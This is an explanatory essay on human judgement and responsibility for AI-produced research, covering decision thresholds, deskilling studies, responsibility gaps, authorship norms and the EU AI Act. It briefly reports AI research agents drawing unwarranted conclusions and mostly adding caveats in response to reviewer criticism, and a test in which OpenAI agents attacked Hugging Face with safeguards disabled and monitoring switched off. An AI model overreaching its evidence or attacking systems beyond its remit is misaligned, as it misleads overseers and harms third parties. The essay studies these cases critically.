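Suppose acting on a false claim does 9 times as much harm as ignoring a true one, and correct decisions do no harm. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected harm is 9(1 − p) from acting on it and p from ignoring it. Acting has the lower expected harm when 9(1 − p) is less than p, so the threshold for acting is a probability of 90%. The threshold would be 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad, and 99% if acting on a false claim were 99 times as bad as ignoring a true one.

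An AI system may estimate how likely a claim is to be true and how much harm each possible error would do, but deciding how much worse one error is than the other requires a value judgement. Suppose the AI estimates that acting on the claim would cause 18 deaths if the claim is false, and that ignoring it would allow 2 deaths if it is true. Someone who counts all deaths equally considers the first error 9 times as bad as the second, and so should act only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. Someone who thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as allowing one gets a ratio of 18 and a threshold of 94.7%. If the AI puts the probability at 93%, the first person should act and the second should not, although they agree about every fact. A more accurate AI could change the 93% estimate, but it could not show that either person's weights are mistaken.

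Calibration matters most near the threshold. If claims that the AI rates at 93% are true only 85% of the time, acting on one has an expected loss of 1.35 and ignoring it only 0.85, so the first person should not act either.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and leave the value judgements to whoever has to act. An AI system that reports only a probability seems to fit this division of labour. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that it is the right one. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas made the more practical objection that scientists also risk error earlier in their work, for instance when they decide how to classify an unclear observation. In one of her examples, pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides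 over the years, from a study of the toxic pollutant dioxin, counted different numbers of tumours.

An AI system's 93% can likewise depend on how somebody labelled doubtful cases in its training data. Users can limit this problem by asking for the probability under each way of labelling them. If the answers are 93% and 91%, and the threshold is 90%, the choice of labelling doesn't affect the decision. If they are 93% and 86%, somebody has to judge how to treat the doubtful cases, and the person who sets the cost ratio should know that the decision depends on this judgement.

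### Can experts tell which ideas are good?

If people should choose the questions because they are good at it, experts should be able to recognise a promising idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers one idea about language models to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that experts had given the ideas alone.

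| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The human ideas ended up ahead on every measure, but with only 43 ideas the differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores is much stronger. People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out the AI ideas, compared with 113 for the human ideas, which might explain part of the fall, although reviewers rated the two groups' code as equally good.

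This is weak support for human judgement. Experts preferred the AI ideas on paper, so a funder who followed their ratings would have backed ideas that turned out no better, and perhaps worse, than the human ones. The experts' first scores also predicted the later ones poorly. Seeing the results helped, but that takes time and money, not an unusual gift for spotting good questions. The AI model was also old by 2026.

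Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, surveyed far more people but carried out none of the ideas. They gave AI models the puzzle and background from recent papers, without the papers' own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses generated from their own papers. They were more willing to adopt an idea the more it resembled their own, even though they rated such ideas as less novel. How likely an idea was to be true affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas but did not rate them worse. They may be prejudiced against AI ideas, or they may have noticed problems that the ratings did not cover.

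Bao and colleagues also trained an AI model on these ratings. Given pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that the scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So an AI system can learn a good deal of what scientists currently like, including their fondness for their own ideas. Bao and colleagues argue that learning how a community revises its standards is harder, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this. The experiment also could not show whether the preferred ideas would succeed, and the ratings in the earlier experiment give reason to doubt that they would.

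### An agent that gave up too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI judgement over a whole project. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computation and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

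The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. The agents went wrong in deciding how much evidence was enough and what their results meant. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals that might show when a model's data had changed, and concluded from their failure that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

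Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment has a 40% chance of detecting the effect if the method works and a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. After a negative result, the method still has about a 39% chance of working (0.30 / 0.775), so a good researcher would run a larger experiment before dropping it.

The agents' own AI reviewer had pointed out many of these weaknesses over about 15 rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. But because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the stricter reviewer would have recommended accepting a good one.

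Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some reviewers also helped write the study, and its leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. But no human team tried to answer the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. The results are good evidence that these agents lacked judgement that the authors had, but they do not show how much better the agents would have done with an author directing them, which a laboratory would want to know. Because the agents failed for lack of skill, a later model may not fail in the same way.

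### What happens to judgement that people stop using

People may lack the skill to judge AI results because they have lost it, or because they relied on AI before learning it. The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

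The patients examined before and after the AI arrived were different people, and the two groups differed in age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a decline. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The doctors were also busier after the AI arrived, so tiredness may have contributed. The figures include 795 examinations from before and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

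A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after stopping. Allowing for chance, the rate could still have dropped to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' performance fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect wears off. If so, the Polish doctors still had the skill but had got into the habit of looking less carefully.

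The evidence that AI can stop people from learning in the first place is somewhat stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise AI. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who let it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may be due to how curious they were. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember a month later.

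*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 54 students who built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. Students with the agent built better games but understood their code much less well. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares two kinds of help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though people who ask for help may also differ from those who do not.

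*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that such experiments do not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The experiments also measure fairly narrow skills, such as spotting a polyp or a programming error. None of them tested whether people get worse at choosing a research question, which is a different kind of skill. It very likely takes practice too, but researchers have yet to measure how much.

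### A veto that nobody could use

Many plans for supervising AI give a person the final say. Her veto is nominal if she lacks the time, information, competence or power to refuse a bad result in practice.

Suppose a scientist has to approve 400 AI-designed experiments a week, and it takes her half an hour to examine one properly. In a 40-hour week she can examine 80, so she approves the other 320 without knowing what is in them. More time would not help if the system showed her only its final design and not the alternatives it had rejected, or if she had never learned to design such experiments herself. She would also have little power to refuse an experiment she knew was bad if her employer had already promised the results to a sponsor and would not renew her contract if she delayed them.

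The authors who graded the AI papers for Kirgis and colleagues had a real veto over them. They knew the subject, had the finished paper in front of them and lost nothing by rejecting it. The case of the students with the coding agent is less clear. They could see and reject each change the agent proposed, but some accepted changes automatically, and those students tended to understand the code less well. They could still reject changes, but had given up the information they needed to do it well. A law that requires human oversight may produce many vetoes of this kind.

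A reviewer who has never refused a result may still have a real veto, since the AI may have made no mistakes. But if checks elsewhere show that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 results without a refusal has probably let about 20 errors through.

The competence a person needs depends on why she has the veto. A scientist whose job is to catch errors in the mosquito gene has to understand genetics well enough to find them. The people who live near the release site don't need that expertise, but they need time to discuss the release and they need to know what it is for, how likely it is to go wrong, what would happen to them if it did, and that nobody could reverse the release. They also have to be able to refuse beforehand, because nobody could act on their refusal afterwards.

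## Who answers for a result that nobody understands

A reviewer who has let 20 wrong AI results through may have to account for one of them. Suppose it was a table of drug doses, a hospital used it, and a patient died. When the family asks who was responsible, they could mean four things. Whatever caused the death is *causally responsible*, even if it is something that is never at fault, such as a storm or an AI system. People are *to blame* if they did wrong without a good excuse. They are *answerable* if others are entitled to ask them for their reasons. They are *liable* if the law makes them pay compensation or accept a penalty.

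Causation, liability, answerability and blame often fall on different parties. Here the AI system helped cause the death, the hospital may be liable, and the reviewer is answerable for approving the table. If she followed a careful procedure and nobody could have spotted the error, perhaps no one is to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a situation in which harm or error occurs and no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), writing about machines that learn from experience. Applied to AI results, his argument is roughly this:

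1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew enough about what she was doing.
2. The people who build and use a learning system cannot predict what it will produce, so they lack this knowledge, and without it they have no real control.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when the system produces a harmful error, nobody is responsible.

Premise 1 is plausible for blame, since few people would blame a driver for a brake failure that no inspection could have revealed. But it is false for liability, because the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have foreseen. It is doubtful for answerability, because someone who did not know what was wrong at the time may still have a duty to find out afterwards. So the argument shows at most that sometimes nobody is to blame.

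Premise 2 also needs care, because people who cannot predict a particular error may still know that there will be errors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. The error ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Presumably nobody at the company knew about the wrong sign, but a representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification. If that meant 186 of the 372 groups, and each independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error was about 85%.

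Philosophers call this kind of reply *tracing*, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. OpenAI likewise chose to publish results it had not fully checked.

Tracing shows which decision to examine, but not whether it was wrong. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company also promised quick corrections and keeps the earlier versions public. A false lemma published with a warning usually does little damage, but a hospital that released a false dose table on the same terms would deserve blame, because the table could kill someone before the correction arrived.

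Tracing works less well if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, an objection Manuel Vargas made to tracing in general in 2005. Suppose the gene for malaria-resistant mosquitoes spreads to another species in a way no biologist had imagined. The researchers knew that something might go wrong, but something might go wrong with almost anything people do. They may not be to blame for the particular failure, but they are still answerable for releasing something they could neither explain nor recall.

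### Duties and payments that do not depend on knowledge

A ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while she is asleep, because it was her job to put a competent officer on watch. Laboratory heads and journal editors have similar duties. An institution can therefore prevent some responsibility gaps by appointing someone in advance to answer for AI results.

The head of a laboratory can answer for relying on an AI system and for correcting its mistakes, but her job title does not give her the informed epistemic responsibility that Koskinen asks for, because that requires knowledge nobody has.

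The law can also make someone pay without proof of fault, which is called *strict liability*. A person who keeps a tiger is usually liable if it escapes and hurts someone, however strong the cage was. A new EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume that point if the claimant shows it is likely.

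A company has less reason to check an opaque system's results if victims can't prove what went wrong. Suppose a system gives 10,000 recommendations, 10 of them are wrong, and each wrong one does $50,000 of harm. The harm averages $50 per recommendation. A check that costs $20 per recommendation and catches 90% of the errors would prevent an average of $45 of harm, so a company that has to pay for all the harm would buy it. If only one victim in ten can prove what happened, the check saves the company just $4.50 in damages, which is less than it costs.

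Product liability does not cover most false claims. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive also excludes information as such. It is less clear how courts will treat advice that a program generates for one user. A false theorem is an easier case because it rarely injures anyone, so there is usually nobody to compensate. Where strict liability does apply, it determines who pays if a result does harm, but it gives people no reason to believe the result.

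### Four gaps and a crumple zone

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that talk of a single gap hides several problems:

- In a *culpability gap*, someone suffers a wrongful harm for which nobody deserves blame.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own actions to those affected, because they acted on a system they do not understand.
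- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from an institution with power over them.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system do not know what they should do to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to do it.

A measure that closes one gap may leave the others open. Dismissing the reviewer after the patient's death might satisfy the demand for someone to blame, but the hospital still could not explain the dose. If it published every dose the AI had recommended, the public would learn more, but nobody would yet have the job of comparing those doses with the ones doctors normally use. That comparison is part of active responsibility, and it would probably have done the patient more good than anything the hospital could do afterwards.

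Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is *meaningful human control*. A system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person involved in designing or using it has to understand its capabilities and accept responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to understand every result. A pharmacist could meet the second condition if she knew which kinds of dose the system tends to get wrong.

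People may look for a culprit even when nobody deserves blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that the desire to punish could lead them to pick a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a related danger. A *moral crumple zone* is a person with little control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

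A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, fits this idea fairly well. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching a video on her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for failing to guard against drivers' inattention, which is predictable when a machine does nearly all the driving.

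The reviewer with 400 experiments to approve each week is at similar risk. She signs every approval, although her employer decided how much time she would have.

Companies can also shift blame onto the AI. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses them of trying to "launder responsibility to the tools they build". It cites a test in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It argues that OpenAI presented the attack as a frightening result of the agents' abilities, although OpenAI had disabled safeguards and had not used its routine monitoring. The agents may have caused the attack, but that does not excuse the people who set up the test.

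### What the authorship rules require

Research journals assign responsibility mainly through authorship. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. It holds authors fully responsible for their papers, including any parts an AI tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also ruled out AI authors that year. Its rules require each author to contribute substantially, draft or critically review the text, approve the final version and be accountable for all of it.

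Under the ICMJE's rules, being accountable means ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of the work. A biologist can promise this for a statistical analysis she could not do herself, because she can go back to the statistician who did it. If an AI model did the analysis, she can keep her promise only if somebody can investigate what the model did. Investigating may be easy when the model wrote a program but very hard when it labeled a tissue image.

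In mathematics, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2 June 2026) states that when researchers use automated techniques in published work, responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", as does responsibility for complete and accurate citations. It also states that neither credit nor responsibility should go to an AI system. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

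The word "exclusively" could turn authors into a crumple zone. A young mathematician might take the blame for an invented citation while the company that sold her the model bears no responsibility. But the declaration also calls for public oversight of the AI industry, and for companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another. The best reading is therefore that "exclusively" excludes machines from responsibility, and that companies remain responsible for their products. The author can also protect herself by not publishing what she cannot check, a choice the driver of a test car does not have once the car is moving. She is less free to make that choice if her job depends on publishing quickly.

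### What an author promises

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, describes a stricter norm, under which a mathematical paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group points out that a person can now prompt an AI system to produce an argument without being able to do any of these things.

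Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, try to state the minimum precisely. For a claim g, P(g) = 1 means that someone presents it as warranted, V(g) = 1 means that a human-controlled process of verification is complete, and R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. Their condition is:

If P(g) = 1, then V(g) = 1 and R(g) is not empty.

This condition is the same however much of the work an AI did. Only people can belong to R(g), and Stoyanov and Ilieva add that naming a person who had no real control is not enough. That would rule out using the overworked reviewer as a signatory. They also expect a responsible author to understand the essential chain of evidence and inference and to be ready to explain and defend it, though she need not be able to reproduce every step.

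Alpöge did not meet this last requirement when he released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He said the Lean code should settle any doubt, so in effect he vouched for the check rather than the argument.

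Vouching for a formal check can be an honest and valuable promise. The person who vouches promises that the formal statement is the intended theorem, that the proof uses no hidden assumptions, that reliable checkers accepted it, and that she will correct the record if any of this turns out to be false. Other people can share the promise. Once the Lean and Mathlib communities had announced their confidence in the proof, Alpöge was no longer the only person to ask about the check.

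That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But it leaves out at least one duty in the Leiden Declaration, attribution, because a proof checker does not show whose ideas a proof uses. An author cannot know whom to credit for the ideas in 17 million lines of code that nobody has read. The declaration allows her to say so, which is better than giving a confident but incomplete list of references. Attribution was already bitterly disputed. Information Age (2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies, and the proof's Lean code cannot settle the dispute.

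Some mathematicians think the demand for understanding is out of date. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that some human proofs are already too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb. His example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of finite symmetry), which takes up thousands of pages. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces, and he doesn't consider that a defect.

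The history of that classification partly supports both sides. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with a proof of about 1,200 pages. So people who understood the argument still vouched for an incomplete proof, and a formal check might have served them better. But specialists could say which part was missing and who had worked on it, while the Riemann proof had no such community of specialists on the day of its release.

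It seems reasonable to let a person vouch for the check of a proof, as long as she does not present this as vouching for the argument. A paper could separately name who answers for the formal statement, the checking and the explanation, and name nobody for the explanation until someone can answer for it. Outside mathematics, vouching for a check gives less assurance. Someone who vouches for the test of an image classifier may be able to promise only that 98% of its labels are right.

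### Who has to make sense of the results?

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners issued a statement on 11 September 2026, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks and rushing to announce solutions without properly describing the new ideas or earlier work. They add that these ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. In their view, whether AI helps or harms mathematics depends largely on decisions by the people who control it.

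Their complaint is more about active responsibility than blame. A company can produce a result quickly and leave others to do the slow work of understanding it. In Information Age, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved in October. He told her the paper was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She asks who should make sense of such papers.

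If two referees each spent 40 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts, that work would take 57,760 hours, or about 32 years for one person working full-time. Formal proofs reduce this burden, but at release only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with checking code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Within days, OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, which is a good reason to check results before publishing them.

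Although the manuscripts were free and nobody is required to read them, a doctoral student whose thesis problem is on the list cannot ignore them. She has to find out whether the solution is correct before she knows whether she still has a thesis. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results, which would offset part of the burden it has placed on others.

### Advice without power

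OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice for the October release. AGMAI says that its members are unpaid, that it has no decision-making power at any company, and that responsibility for a company's decisions "will rest with that company". Business Standard reported in *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* that OpenAI formed the group, but AGMAI says OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board and they set up an independent group instead.

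OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced the arrangement on 21 September and reported that the company's model had solved more than 100 open problems. NPR reports that the company did not want the group's advice on how fast to proceed, but the group gave some in its recommendations of 29 September. These drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and begin by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. A week later, OpenAI published the results of giving about 4,000 problems to such a model.

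OpenAI did follow some of the more detailed advice by publishing the manuscripts, the number of problems attempted, the average computing cost and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. However, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing cost of each problem. Lean can check a theorem but not a company's account of how it was produced, such as OpenAI's claim that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt. In the Engadget article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

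Engadget also writes that the advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, whereas International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second report is more consistent with the group's role. The confusion shows how advisers can lend authority to results they have not checked. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in the blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026), argues that OpenAI ignored the group's recommendations. He also criticises the group for leaving it to the mathematical community to assess whether OpenAI had followed them. His first charge is exaggerated, given what OpenAI disclosed, but his second is fair, because the advisers knew better than anyone what they had meant.

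Mathematicians have few ways to penalise a company that does not answer to them. The Association for Human Mathematics has called on them to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott might deprive the company of some expertise and goodwill, but would not oblige it to explain anything.

### A proof under wraps and an unclaimed prize

OpenAI handled its next major result in nearly the opposite way. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. Proving this is one part of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

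OpenAI announced the result before publishing the proof. It can therefore take some of the credit while nobody outside the committee can find a mistake, and other researchers have to decide whether to keep working on a problem that may be solved. Checking a proof before publishing it is sensible, and the October manuscripts would have benefited from more checking. But the company could have had the same protection against error, without putting other researchers in this position, by saying nothing until the committee was satisfied. Until people can read the proof, the committee can answer for its decision about the release but cannot answer publicly for the theorem.

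The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, has to decide how to assign credit. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". In December 2026, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quoted him as saying "We haven't decided." According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a solution must appear in a suitable journal, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and win wide acceptance. Only people can receive the money, and the rules do not mention AI.

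International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that no journal had published a complete, readable version of the Riemann proof by December. The two-year waiting period has therefore not begun, and an award before the end of 2028 would require a change in the rules. For most proofs, the delay gives mathematicians time to find errors. Here Lean has done most of the error checking, so the delay would mainly give them time to understand the argument.

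Alpöge has a claim to credit because he chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement, and found a substitute for a step that does not work for whole numbers. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The Leiden Declaration links credit for a result with responsibility for its correctness, which suggests a way to decide who should get credit. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. If he does, he will be able to answer for the whole proof, and the case for giving him the prize will be much stronger. If somebody else explains it first, the institute will have a harder choice.

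### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the main European rule on human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

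Article 14 does not require an overseer to explain why a particular output is correct, so it could permit the use of an opaque system whose track record is well understood. It also sets no minimum time for each decision, so the reviewer's lack of time would remain a problem unless a regulator counted time as part of the support she is owed.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

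Even then, Article 14 will have little effect on research. The Act exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, and it generally does not cover research on an AI system before its release. A commercial chatbot that a mathematician uses may not qualify for this exemption, but proving theorems is not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 14 would not have applied to the Riemann proof, the October manuscripts or the Yang–Mills proof. It could apply to the hospital's dose table if the software that produced the table counts as a high-risk medical device.

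The researchers with the mosquito gene would face stricter rules for another reason. EU law forbids releasing a genetically modified organism without official consent, and applicants must submit an assessment of the environmental risks. This applies whether a person or an AI system designed the gene. An applicant whose only evidence was an AI system's prediction that the gene would stay in one species would have a weak case.
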